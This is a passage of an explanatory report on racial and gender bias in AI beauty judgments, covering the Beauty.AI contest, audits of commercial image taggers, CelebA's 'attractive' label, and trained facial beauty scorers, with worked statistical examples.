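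Testing that charge requires knowing what share of entrants had dark skin, and nobody outside the company knows that. The nearest figures are the 7% of entrants from India and the 1% from Africa. If that combined 8% were the dark-skinned share, one would expect 3.5 dark-skinned winners, and the chance of one or none would be about 12%. But country is a poor guide to skin colour. Some Indian entrants may have been light-skinned, and the 8% leaves out Black entrants from the United States, the second most common source of entries after Russia.

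The answer depends heavily on the missing figure, the share of entrants who had dark skin. If it was 15%, the chance of at most one dark-skinned winner falls to 0.7%, and bias becomes a much better explanation than luck. If it was only 1%, even one such winner is more than would be expected by chance. The discarded selfies complicate the calculation, because people whose photographs the software threw out could not win, whether or not they are counted as entrants.

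Several outlets, including Motherboard, made the absence look more dramatic by reporting 600,000 entrants. Motherboard calculated that the algorithms had passed over 40,000 Indians and 9,000 Africans. Youth Laboratories' press release *Beauty.AI 3.0 Postponed Due to Ethical Concerns* (2016) gives the total as just over 6,000. With the same percentages, that makes about 420 entrants from India and 60 from Africa. The correction doesn't change the chance calculations, because they depend on shares rather than totals.

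The programs scored thousands of people, and comparing all those scores by skin tone would have shown a gap much more reliably than a list of 44 names. It could also have shown which of the five programs was responsible. In its launch announcement, *Second Beauty Contest, Where Humans Are Judged by Robots Beauty.AI 2.0 Launches* (2016), the company invited developers to test their algorithms on the contest's data, but it never published the entry data in full. Mic asked for the entrants' demographics but had received no answer when it published *These are the most beautiful people, according to a computer algorithm*.

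### What the organisers did next

Zhavoronkov defended the results in August, when most complaints came from contestants who thought the winners were plain. He disagreed with some of the programs but thought that "in general it turned out to be good". After *The Guardian* raised the question of race in September, the company received hundreds of critical emails, and partners sent warning letters.

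On 17 September 2016 Youth Laboratories postponed its third contest and promised a task force to write guidelines against discrimination by algorithms. Kiselev maintained that the claims about the contest were "not justified", but conceded that they pointed to a major problem in machine learning. Georgievskaya said that the organisers did not agree with the results and had not expected anyone to take them seriously. This fits poorly with the contest's stated purpose of developing an impartial way to analyse human appearance.

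The following year, members of the same circle applied their software to company boards. In *Evaluating race and sex diversity in the world's largest companies*, Chekanov, Mamoshina and colleagues (2017) used neural networks to predict the race, sex and age of 7,207 executives from photographs. Their system could predict only three races, and it classified 79.7% of the executives as white, 16.7% as Asian and 3.6% as Black. They hoped that removing "the human factor" would make such reports unbiased, but the software correctly identified the sex of only about 75% of the executives. At the Dutch bank ING, it put the share of women at 43%, when the true figure was 27%.

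Georgievskaya went on to run Haut.AI, a company that analyses skin from selfies, and co-wrote *How artificial intelligence adopts human biases* (2023), a review of bias in skincare software. Microsoft's *Beyond skin deep* (2026) reports that Haut.AI now uses the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a chart of ten shades from light to dark, to reduce bias and make its skin tone analysis more consistent across lighting conditions. Recording each entrant's shade on such a chart would have supplied the figure missing from the 2016 contest.

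## Attractiveness tags in commercial image taggers

*Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) ran the same 597 portraits through six image taggers sold to software developers, and compared the tags by gender and race. The study had the output for every person, whereas the organisers of Beauty.AI published 44 winners and never released the thousands of scores behind them. Three of the taggers produced tags about people's looks. All three did so more for women than for men, and one of them, Clarifai, did so less for Black people than for any other group. The tags date from October 2018, and the services have changed since then.

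### Six taggers and 597 portraits

Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft ran four of the taggers, and Clarifai and Imagga, two smaller computer vision firms, ran the others. A developer building a dating app, for instance, can send a picture to such a service and get back a list of tags without training a model. Several of the sellers don't publish the full list of possible tags, so the developer may not learn that "sexy" is one of them until it appears on a customer's photograph.

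The portraits come from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists created to study topics such as prejudice and attraction. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera with a neutral expression, so differences in clothes, pose or background cannot explain a gap between groups. The people pictured reported their own race and gender.

| Group | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
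| Black | 104 | 93 | 197 |
| White | 90 | 93 | 183 |
| Asian | 57 | 52 | 109 |
| Latino | 56 | 52 | 108 |
| All groups | 307 | 290 | 597 |

Three researchers separately grouped the tags by meaning, then met until they agreed on 16 themes, which they sorted into four families. Demographic tags describe a person's apparent gender, age or race. Concrete tags name visible things, such as hair. Abstract tags, such as "friendly", are inferences about something the picture does not show. The fourth family contains tags that made no sense for a portrait, such as "doughnut". Words about a person's looks went into "judgment", a theme in the abstract family.

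| Tagger | Different tags used | Judgment tags | Portraits with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32 | none | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95 | attractive, cute, fine looking, pretty, sexy, strange | 72% |
| Google | 48 | beauty | 5% |
| Imagga | 54 | attractive, cute, handsome, pretty, sexy | 98% |
| Microsoft | 71 | none | 0% |
| IBM Watson | 75 | none | 0% |

Google's 5% comes to 32 portraits, all of women. None of the six taggers used "beautiful" in 2018, so the audit provides only indirect evidence, from near-synonyms, on Katzman and colleagues' claim about that word.

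The same team also paid people in the United States and India to describe the portraits, and published all the tags in a dataset. *Social B(eye)as* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019) reports that the American workers used 100 different judgment words and the Indian workers 158. The workers also produced a few plainly racist or sexist tags, which no tagger did. The taggers used far fewer judgment words than the workers, but Imagga applied at least one of its five to nearly every portrait.

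### How much gender and race explained

For each portrait, Kyriakou and colleagues calculated the share of tags that were judgments of the person's looks, such as "pretty". The share averaged 5% for Clarifai, or one of its 20 tags per portrait, and 13% for Imagga, or between one and two of roughly eleven.

They then ran an analysis of variance, which separates the variation among the portraits that follows group membership from the rest. Eta squared is the share that follows group membership. For example, if two women receive two and four compliments and two men receive none and two, the overall average is 2, and the squared distances from it are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 8. If each person's number is replaced with the average for their gender, 3 for the women and 1 for the men, the squared distances from 2 are 1 each, or 4 in total. Eta squared is 4/8 = 0.5, so gender accounts for half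 of the variation.

| Tagger | Gender | Race | Interaction of gender and race | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Imagga | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

All the effects of gender and race in the table are statistically significant. In follow-up comparisons, Clarifai gave Black people a smaller share of judgment tags than Asian, Latino or white people. Imagga gave Asian people a larger share than each of the other groups, and Black and white people did not differ significantly. Only Clarifai, then, gave Black people a smaller share than every other group. Kyriakou and colleagues do not break down Google's 32 portraits by race, so its results cannot be compared on this point.

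The interaction means the racial gaps differed between women and men. The article does not report which gender had the wider gap or the label rates for each racial group, so a reader cannot work out how many Black and white women Clarifai labeled "pretty".

Eta squared also makes the racial gap at Clarifai look smaller relative to the gender gap than it was, because it depends on the square of the distance between group averages. When two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the portraits, and their averages lie d standard deviations apart, eta squared equals p(1 − p)d². Women made up 51% of the sample, so the value of 0.44 for gender corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. Black people made up 33%, so the value of 0.07 for race corresponds to a gap of about 0.56 standard deviations if the other three groups had the same average. On that assumption, the gender gap was a little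 over twice as wide as the racial one, although its eta squared is six times as large.

### Which words go on the list

This analysis counts a portrait that Clarifai tagged "strange" the same as one it tagged "pretty", so the share of judgment tags only roughly measures praise. The gap in compliments was wider than the analysis suggests if Clarifai called Black people strange more often than others, and narrower if it did so less often.

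The vocabulary also limited how many compliments a man could get. Kyriakou and colleagues report that Clarifai used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women and "fine looking" for both, although another of the team's studies shows that Clarifai tagged a white man "cute". If men could rarely get more than one compliment and women could get five, part of the large gender effect comes from the number of words available. Comparing how many women and men got at least one compliment might show a smaller difference.

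Matsangidou and Otterbacher (2019), in *What is Beautiful Continues to be Good*, tested four of the same taggers on the same portraits a few months earlier, using a different word list. Three native English speakers chose its 15 words, all tags that could describe someone's appearance favourably. The list leaves out "strange" but includes "casual", "smile" and "smiling". By this list, almost 5% of the Microsoft tagger's tags appear to be about attractiveness, whereas Kyriakou and colleagues found none that judged looks. The likely reason is that the list includes "smiling", one of Microsoft's ten most frequent tags, which the tagger gave to people who were not smiling.

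Imagga's results are also hard to interpret because it often gave women masculine tags. By Kyriakou and colleagues' count, 465 of the 597 people got mostly masculine tags, including about 180 of the 307 women, and only one person got mostly feminine tags. One Asian woman's tags included "beard", "guy" and "handsome", and a white woman was tagged "attractive", "handsome" and "male". Words like "handsome" add to women's total of judgment tags, but a woman may not take them as compliments when they appear with tags like "beard".

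Imagga also doesn't fit the complaint about withheld praise very well. It gave nearly everyone in every group a judgment tag, leaving only about a dozen portraits without one. The differences between groups could partly reflect the length of its tag lists, which varied, unlike Clarifai's, because one "attractive" is a larger share of eight tags than of sixteen.

Wang and colleagues searched a captioning system's output for inherently demeaning words. By their best estimate, there were none in 17,360 captions for one collection of photographs and 28 in 14,560 captions for another. Captions written by people contained more. This search would not detect a system that called white women "beautiful" and Black women only "women". A separate test for stereotyping included words about attractiveness, but its results combine them with words for mood, occupation and ethnicity.

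### Where Clarifai's racial gap may come from

Clarifai often failed to recognise Black women as women, which may explain part of the gap. Matsangidou and Otterbacher counted a person's gender as correctly implied when the tagger used only words for that gender. Clarifai did this for 59% of Black people, against 72% of white, 75% of Asian and 76% of Latino people. It got practically all the men right, so nearly all its errors concerned women, and the figures for women alone can be estimated.

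| Group | Women given only feminine gender words by Clarifai |
|---|---|
| Black | 23 of 104 (22%) |
| White | 39 of 90 (43%) |
| Asian | 30 of 57 (53%) |
| Latina | 30 of 56 (54%) |

Clarifai applied most of its complimentary tags to women. If it applied them only to faces it had tagged as women's, Black women whom it failed to tag "woman" would also have missed out on "pretty". The causes could also run the other way, and the software may be less likely to tag a face "woman" if it does not classify the face as pretty. Anyone could test the first explanation with the published tags by checking whether the racial gap persists among women whom Clarifai tagged as women.

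Some evidence from another service links gender recognition to attractiveness. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that Amazon Rekognition's precision in identifying women was 100% for attractive women and 88.96% for unattractive ones. Precision here is the share of people classified as women who really were women. Amazon's tagger returned no tags about anyone's looks in 2018, so a service can treat people differently by attractiveness without tagging anyone as attractive.

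Another possibility is that Clarifai learned the gap from human taste. Each portrait in the Chicago Face Database has an attractiveness rating from 1 to 7, averaged over at least 30 people. Black women averaged 3.33, white women 3.45, Asian women 3.64 and Latina women 3.81. Among men, Black men had the highest average, at 3.17. Overall, Black people scored about 3.25 and white people 3.20, although Clarifai gave Black people fewer judgment tags.

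The human raters were told to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, for example to judge an Asian man against other Asian men. Their ratings are therefore little help in determining how people would rank one race against another, and cannot be used to tell whether Clarifai was harsher on Black people than human raters are or copied a gap in human judgments.

Matsangidou and Otterbacher found that the use of attractiveness tags correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 for Clarifai and 0.32 for Imagga. They describe the relationship as strong, but the ratings account for only about 6% and 10% of the variation in tag use. The brightness of the face generally had a stronger correlation, at 0.49 for men and 0.40 for women for Clarifai's tags, and 0.38 and 0.32 for Imagga's. Clarifai also gave fewer of these tags to people with wide noses and full lips.

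Matsangidou and Otterbacher interpret brightness as a sign of youth, but it is at least as likely to reflect skin colour, because a third of the people in the portraits are Black and everyone stands in front of the same background. The correlations pool all the races, so they could arise simply because Clarifai tagged Black people as attractive less often, for whatever reason. Calculating them within each race would show whether Clarifai also applied these tags more often to Black people with lighter skin and narrower noses, a pattern that would narrow the beauty standard as well as lower a group's share of praise.

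### Looks for women and intelligence for men

Clarifai tagged 55 portraits with "intelligence", and 53 of them showed men. It gave the tag to 18% of the men and less than 1% of the women, a ratio of about 28 to 1. A picture of someone in a grey T-shirt doesn't show how intelligent they are. More generally, Clarifai gave men more tags for character traits than women, with an eta squared of 0.30, and gave Asian people fewer than any other group.

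The contrast helps interpret the extra compliments for women, which, as argued earlier, need not mean more esteem. A tagger limited to 20 words has to leave some out, and Clarifai's descriptions of women included more words about looks, including praise, and fewer of the words about character that might make someone take a woman seriously.

The same division appears in pictures of people with the same job. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) ran Google's tagger on the official portraits of members of the United States Congress. After adjusting for age, race and party, they estimated that a congresswoman's portrait received 5.3 labels for physical traits and 3 for occupations, compared with 1.8 and 4.7 for a congressman's. The tagger applied "beauty" mostly to women, and the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men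 was "television presenter". Race made no substantial difference to the labels.

Most of these appearance labels are not compliments. According to Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best*, the ten most frequent labels for congresswomen included "chin", "hairstyle" and "brown hair", and none was a compliment. The congressmen's list began with "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". Measuring how often a tagger applies "beautiful" would miss this attention to women's bodies.

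Schwemmer and colleagues found that people who checked Google's labels on a sample of the politicians' Twitter pictures mostly agreed with them, so the labels were usually correct. The bias was in which labels the tagger applied to women and which to men. Women in the portraits were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair, yet the tagger labelled more than half of the women "hairstyle" and almost none of the men. It applied "smile" to over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men, although the researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling. Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers also gave women and men different kinds of labels. Amazon's, for example, labelled some congresswomen "teen" or "kid", although the youngest was 34.

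Rondina, Vinci and colleagues found a similar pattern in Clarifai's labels in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), a study they had prepared for a 2023 conference. They used 400 photographs, half of them of people with Down syndrome. In both halves, Clarifai applied labels about looks more often to women and labels about education and skills more often to men.

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) examines the labels in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, and argues that women may receive more favourable labels and still face stricter expectations about their appearance. Suppose a dataset labels 60% of women and 40% of men attractive, but women get the label only if they are young and wear make-up, while men get it at any age. Comparing the two rates would suggest that the labels favour women, but it would not show the stricter standard women have to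 meet.

### Do attractive faces get better tags in general?

People tend to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. The effect appeared among the raters of the Chicago portraits, whose scores for attractiveness and trustworthiness correlated at 0.55 for men and 0.59 for women.

Matsangidou and Otterbacher looked for the same effect in the taggers. They split the portraits at the middle attractiveness rating and counted words with positive emotional meaning, using a standard dictionary for text analysis. All four taggers used more positive words for the more attractive half, but the effect was tiny (eta squared between 0.0006 and 0.006). Race had a larger effect (0.02 to 0.03). Clarifai, for example, used more positive words for Asian and white people than for Black people.

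Even the tiny effect may not be a halo effect. "Handsome" and "attractive" were among Imagga's ten most frequent tags, and none of the ten described a mood or a virtue, so most of the positive words the dictionary found in Imagga's output were probably compliments on looks. If so, the test shows only that Imagga tagged attractive people as attractive. Positive words and "attractiveness" words made up exactly the same average share of Microsoft's tags, which suggests that both counts consisted of "smiling". A test for a halo effect would have to exclude all words about looks and expression and count only the remaining positive words, such as Clarifai's "friendly" and "intelligence".

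### Which descriptions people think are fair

People who see the tags may not object to them, whatever an audit finds. In *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) showed 320 Americans one portrait each, with two descriptions. Participants did not know that one description came from Clarifai and the other from paid workers. The researchers removed words for gender and age, because Clarifai's mistakes about these had put nearly everyone off in a trial run. They asked participants to imagine a dating site that used the tags for searches, and to choose the fairer description.

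Overall, 67% chose the workers' tags and 31% chose Clarifai's. The table gives the share who preferred the workers' tags for each portrait, with 40 participants per portrait.

| Person in the portrait | Average-looking | Attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 78% | 70% |
| White woman | 93% | 48% |
| Black man | 65% | 78% |
| White man | 75% | 28% |

Clarifai's tags did well with participants only for the two attractive white people. The wording of the descriptions suggests that participants may just have preferred the kinder list in each case. The workers had called the attractive white man "angry" and mentioned his "messy hair" and "small ears", while Clarifai called him "fine-looking" and "friendly". Clarifai used the same two compliments for the attractive Black man, but the workers had written "happy expression", "smile" and "trusted". This explanation is simpler than the other possibility,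 that people find a tagger fair when it flatters those whom society already favours.

When explaining their choice, participants who chose Clarifai's tags mentioned politeness or offensiveness in 30% of cases, compared with 7% for those who chose the workers' tags. The latter group was more likely to mention whether the words were objective. Some participants thought a description should stick to visible facts, and others thought opinions about looks belonged on a dating site.

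Each participant in the experiment saw only one person, so none could have noticed that Clarifai gave flattering tags to one race less often than another. Clarifai had also tagged both the attractive Black woman and the attractive white woman "cute" and "pretty", so comparing their descriptions would have revealed no such gap. The results therefore show how people react to individual tags, not how they would react to unequal label rates.

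### What happened to the tags after 2018

In August 2021, the team sent the same portraits to the services again. *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (Barlas, Krahn and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for five of the six, leaving out IBM because it was about to close its tagger. Google no longer tagged any portrait with "beauty" or with a gender or age. It had announced in 2020 that it would remove gender labels, saying that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance alone. Amazon and Microsoft still used no judgment tags.

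Clarifai still used judgment words, but "beautiful" and "charming" had replaced "attractive" and "strange". The trait words "confidence" and "strength" had also disappeared, but "intelligence" was not listed among the missing tags. Imagga still used its judgment words, along with two new ones, "cover girl" and "smasher" (British slang for a very attractive person). The researchers warn that a tag missing from these portraits may still be in a service's vocabulary and appear on other pictures.

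The 2021 audit seems to be the latest published repeat, and no comparable one from 2025 or 2026 has been found. Its results are too old to show what the services return now. Clarifai, which produced the racial gap, may no longer be available. According to *Best Image Recognition APIs*, a guide by the software vendor Mixpeek, Clarifai's founder and core engineers moved to another company, Nebius, in May 2026, and Clarifai's website was offline when Mixpeek checked it. Apps built on Clarifai may have switched to another tagger, and the audits don't show how those apps describe people now.

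Google still sells its tagger. According to Mixpeek, the first 1,000 pictures a month are free, so a researcher could run all 597 portraits through the tagger at no cost and compare the tags with those from 2018 and 2021.

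## Models that score the beauty of faces

The researchers who audited Clarifai saw only its output, so they could not trace its racial gap to the pictures and labels used to train it. Models that score beauty can be studied more closely, because academics have published several of the sets of rated faces that developers train them on.

### How a beauty scorer is made

A developer collects a few thousand photographs of faces and asks a panel of people to rate each one, say from 1 to 5. Each face's label is its average rating. If five raters give a face 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, its label is 3.2, and the data no longer show that the raters disagreed.

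The developer then trains a neural network to predict the label from the pixels. A program compares each prediction with the label and makes small adjustments to the network's weights to reduce the error. *FairViT-GAN* (Boukhari, 2025) gives the usual measure of error, the average of (y − ŷ)² over all the faces, where y is the label and ŷ is the network's prediction.

Minimizing squared error pushes the network's predictions towards averages. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between two faces labelled 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, while predicting 2 for both gives 0 + 4 = 4. The same arithmetic applies to whole groups. If a panel scores dark-skinned faces 0.2 points lower on average, a network that can detect skin tone reduces its error by scoring those faces lower too, even without race labels.

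Most developers start from a network that already recognises objects. Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, used ResNet-152, a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet. They cropped each photograph to the face, rescaled all the ratings to a 0–1 scale, and replaced the layer that names objects with one that outputs a single number. They first trained only that layer, then two blocks of layers beneath it. They used two thirds of the photographs for training and the rest for checking the results.

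Such models predict the average ratings of the panel they were trained on well. *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.90 between its best network's scores and the panel's averages, with a typical error of 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Individual raters typically differed from the average by 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the network was about twice as close to the average as an ordinary rater. This may be why these scores look authoritative.

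### Who rated the faces

Three public collections matter most here. "Caucasian" is the datasets' own word.

| | SCUT-FBP5500 | MEBeauty | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 5,500 | about 2,500 | 202,599 |
| People shown | 4,000 Asian and 1,500 Caucasian, half of each women | Asian, Black, Caucasian, Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern | 10,177 celebrities |
| Label | Average score, 1 to 5 | Average score, 1 to 10 | "Attractive", yes or no |
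| Raters | 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 | 593 people, mostly of unknown background | 50 paid workers aged 20 to 30 from mainland China |

SCUT-FBP5500 comes from the South China University of Technology. It succeeded a smaller set, which *SCUT-FBP* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2015) introduced, with portraits of 500 Asian women. Liang and colleagues describe the 60 volunteers who rated the faces in SCUT-FBP5500 as Asian. The volunteers' average age was 21.6, while the people pictured were between 15 and 60. A model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 thus learns how Asian people of about student age rate faces, including those of people decades older.

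The volunteers rated Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men in separate batches. Someone who sees only Caucasian men for an hour may start to save the 5 for the best-looking of them, regardless of how they would have rated those faces in a mixed batch. The ratings are therefore unreliable for comparing one group with another, as are those in the Chicago Face Database, but a network trained on all four batches treats a 3 as the same score in each.

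Liang and colleagues write that their raters agreed more about Asian faces than about Caucasian ones, and link this to psychological research on how people see faces of their own race. Their figures show this difference for men's faces (correlations of 0.78 for Asian and 0.74 for Caucasian), but agreement about women's faces was practically equal (0.785 for Asian and 0.788 for Caucasian).

MEBeauty covers more groups, but less is known about its raters. Hamel and Busch state that about 300 people from diverse backgrounds rated each image, but the re-release by its first author, Irina Lebedeva, contains 68,868 attractiveness ratings for 2,462 images, or about 28 per image. The re-release has fields for each rater's gender, ethnicity and age, but they are empty for most raters, so it is impossible to check whether the panel was balanced.

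Each MEBeauty face also had a different set of raters, and some raters scored more generously than others. The re-release corrects for this, which changes a face's score by up to 1.2 points out of 10. Models trained on the older averages learned from scores that depended partly on which raters happened to see each face. Lebedeva warns that a model trained on the data learns only these raters' preferences, and that nobody should draw conclusions about any ethnic group from them.

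It is unclear how much a different panel would have changed these labels. *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* (2020), a study of women's faces from five countries, notes that earlier research found high agreement on attractiveness within and between cultures, but that narrow age ranges and one-way comparisons had prevented firm conclusions. Such agreement also does not show how the raters would score one group against another.

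Rater bias is a plausible source of racial gaps in beauty scores, but these datasets cannot isolate it. SCUT-FBP5500's raters all came from one broad group, and MEBeauty mostly doesn't record who its raters were.

### CelebA's "attractive" label

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a set of face pictures with more than eight million labels. Each picture has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "eyeglasses", "bald" and "attractive". Developers use CelebA for many purposes besides judging beauty, so its "attractive" labels have spread widely.

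*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) includes a description of the workers that the research group behind the dataset provided. It estimates that each of the 50 workers labelled about 70 images an hour over three months, making some 50 decisions a minute. This seems too high, because 50 people sharing 202,599 images would have about 4,050 each, or fewer than six an hour over 90 eight-hour days. The estimate would be right only if about a dozen workers labelled each image. The paper's other criticism holds at any speed. Young Chinese workers were judging mostly Western celebrities, and they had to answer yes or no to a question with no sharp boundary.

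The same critique reports training a simple network on several of the labels. It got "bald" right 98% of the time and "attractive" only 51%, but this gap exaggerates how much harder "attractive" is to learn, because the two labels are not equally common. According to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), fewer than 5% of the pictures have the label "bald", so a program that always answers "not bald" would be right more than 95% of the time. About half the pictures have the label "attractive", so 51% is no better than tossing a coin. A network already trained on ImageNet reached 76% on "attractive".

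*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* predicted the "attractive" label slightly better without using the photographs. Its program used only the other 39 labels and was correct 79% of the time. Youth, lipstick, heavy make-up and a smile generally made a prediction of "attractive" more likely, while a double chin, glasses or grey hair made it less likely. So the workers' judgments followed a fairly conventional pattern, even if they were hurried.

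In CelebA's training set, 67.91% of the women's pictures and 27.93% of the men's are labelled "attractive". *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* grouped the pictures by the set of features they mostly displayed. In the group built around youth, make-up and jewellery, the workers called 75% of women and 28% of men attractive. In a group whose features include grey hair, a double chin and glasses, the shares were 6% and 10%. The women's share was less than a tenth of what it was in the first group, while the men's was about a third. Few women are in the second group, whose features also include facial hair and neckties, so the comparison doesn't show how the workers would have judged a man and a woman who had aged in the same way.

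CelebA has no label for race. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, added labels for skin tone by looking at one picture of each celebrity. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin, and counted medium brown and darker as dark. They then trained a classifier to predict "attractive", and both kinds of error it made favoured light skin. It missed 31% of the dark-skinned pictures that workers had labelled attractive, against 19% of the light-skinned ones. Among pictures that workers had not labelled attractive, it wrongly gave the label to 12% of the dark-skinned and 20% of the light-skinned.

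Sattigeri and colleagues nevertheless write that the data "already has excellent demographic parity". Demographic parity normally means that two groups have equal label rates, but their measure compares total error rates. These are close (18.5% for dark skin and 19.7% for light) because the group with more false negatives also has fewer false positives.

The share of each group labeled attractive can be calculated from the classifier's error rates. If the workers called a share p of a group attractive, the classifier's total error for that group is p times its miss rate plus (1 − p) times its false-alarm rate. Solving for p gives about 35% for dark-skinned celebrities and 53% for light-skinned ones. The classifier labeled about 32% and 52% attractive, so the gap grew from 18 points to about 20. Some of the gap may be due to gender, since the workers called men attractive much less often than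 women, and men may make up a larger share of the dark-skinned celebrities.

### Two scorers and seven groups

Hamel and Busch tested whether a more varied training set makes a fairer scorer. They trained one model on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on MEBeauty, then ran both on FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs that represents seven racial groups in roughly equal numbers. They scored 84,729 of its 86,744 training images, because the cropping software found no face in the rest. These are the average scores, on the scale from 0 to 1.

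| Group | SCUT-trained model | MEBeauty-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |

Hamel and Busch tested all 21 pairs of groups for distributional parity, which means that both groups' scores have the same distribution. The SCUT-trained model's scores met this standard for one pair, presumably white and Hispanic people, whose averages are identical to three decimals. The other model's scores met it for two pairs. Hamel and Busch conclude that such models systematically encode ethnic bias.

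Only 1 or 2 of the 21 pairs passed, but this doesn't show that the differences were large, because a pair failed whenever the difference between its groups was statistically significant. With some 12,000 faces per group, a gap of about 0.003 is significant, which is roughly a hundredth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If the study had used 100 faces per group and found the same averages, most or all of the pairs would have passed.

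Eta squared, which Kyriakou and colleagues applied to the taggers, is a better guide to the size of the gap. Hamel and Busch used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the scores and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Dividing the test's statistic, H, by the number of faces minus one gives eta squared for the ranks. H was 1,675.7 for the SCUT-trained model and 1,716.8 for the other, so race accounts for about 2% of the variation in ranks in both cases, and the rest is variation among people of the same race. With the SCUT-trained model, a randomly chosen Middle Eastern face would score higher than a randomly chosen Southeast Asian one about 62% of the time, the widest gap in that model's column.

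The two models also rank the groups differently. East Asian faces come first with one and fifth with the other. Neither model ranks white faces first, so the results don't show a simple preference for white faces. Both rank Black faces below white faces and near the bottom overall, sixth with one model and last with the other.

Those low scores may have different causes. The SCUT-trained model learned only from Asian and Caucasian faces, so it has to extrapolate when it scores Black ones. MEBeauty includes Black faces, but its raters gave them an average of about 0.52, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for the other five groups. These averages are calculated from figures in Hamel and Busch, by subtracting the SCUT-trained model's average errors on MEBeauty from its average scores. A network trained on such ratings would probably copy the difference.

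The paper's numbers give little support to its further claim that the models amplify society's biases. FairFace has no beauty ratings, so the models' gaps cannot be compared with a human gap. On MEBeauty, which does have ratings, the SCUT-trained model scored Caucasian faces 0.09 higher than Black faces, while the raters had scored them 0.10 higher. Contrary to what Hamel and Busch suggest, the gaps did not grow on FairFace, the balanced collection. The same calculation of eta squared gives about 9% for MEBeauty and 2% for FairFace.

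Another of their tests shows a conflict between two ideas of fairness, equal scores and equal errors. Calculated back in the same way, the average rating from SCUT-FBP5500's young Asian raters was about 3.20 out of 5 for Caucasian faces and 3.08 for Asian faces. The MEBeauty-trained model scored the two groups almost equally. Hamel and Busch count this against it because it overrated Asian faces by more than Caucasian faces. A model's average error for a group is its average score minus the raters' average, so when the raters' averages differ, no model can equalise both the scores and the errors. A developer has to decide whether to reproduce the raters' gap.

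FairFace's photographs are everyday snapshots, and its groups may differ in age, lighting, sharpness or the number of smiles. Hamel and Busch did not adjust for any of these or report women and men separately, so the 2% is not necessarily an effect of race itself. Their study does show that greater variety in the training faces was not enough to remove the gaps, contrary to their expectation. It also shows that the scores mean little outside the dataset a model was trained on. On the other dataset's faces, each model's squared error was two to three times as large, and its typical error for one person was about 0.16, several times the widest gap between groups.

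Biased scorers can also distort research, because social scientists now use them to measure attractiveness. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) scored computer-generated faces automatically and ran two checks on whether its measures favoured white faces. When it adjusted the racial gaps for 38 other facial attributes, it urged caution about one result because the same model had produced both the attributes and the attractiveness score.

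### How a small score gap becomes a large label gap

Even an effect of 2% can matter, because many products don't show the score itself. They give a label, or a place near the top of a list, to faces that score above a cut-off. With the SCUT-trained model, Black faces average 0.46 and Middle Eastern faces 0.50. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.07, and that an app calls a face "beautiful" if it scores above 0.64.

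The cut-off is (0.64 − 0.46)/0.07 = 2.57 standard deviations above the lower average and (0.64 − 0.50)/0.07 = 2 above the higher one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the app would call about 0.5% of the lower-scoring group and 2.3% of the higher-scoring group beautiful. A gap of 0.04 in average scores would therefore make the label more than four times as common in the higher-scoring group.

The result depends a good deal on the assumptions. The 0.07 is invented. If race explains 2% of the variation in the scores, as it does in their ranks, the SCUT-trained model's real spread was closer to 0.11.

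| Standard deviation | Cut-off | Labelled, lower group | Labelled, higher group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.8 points | 4.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 28% | 50% | 22 points | 1.8 |
| 0.11 | 0.64 | 5.1% | 10.2% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 36% | 50% | 14 points | 1.4 |

The ratio between groups is widest when few people receive the praise, because a small shift in scores changes the share of people above a high cut-off by a large factor. A model can therefore give groups nearly equal average scores and still fill the first page of a search for "beautiful" mostly with one group. Hamel and Busch defend their strict standard by arguing that slight disparities can do outsized harm to marginalised groups, and this effect supports their argument for products that pick out the top few per cent.

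### Scorers the public can use

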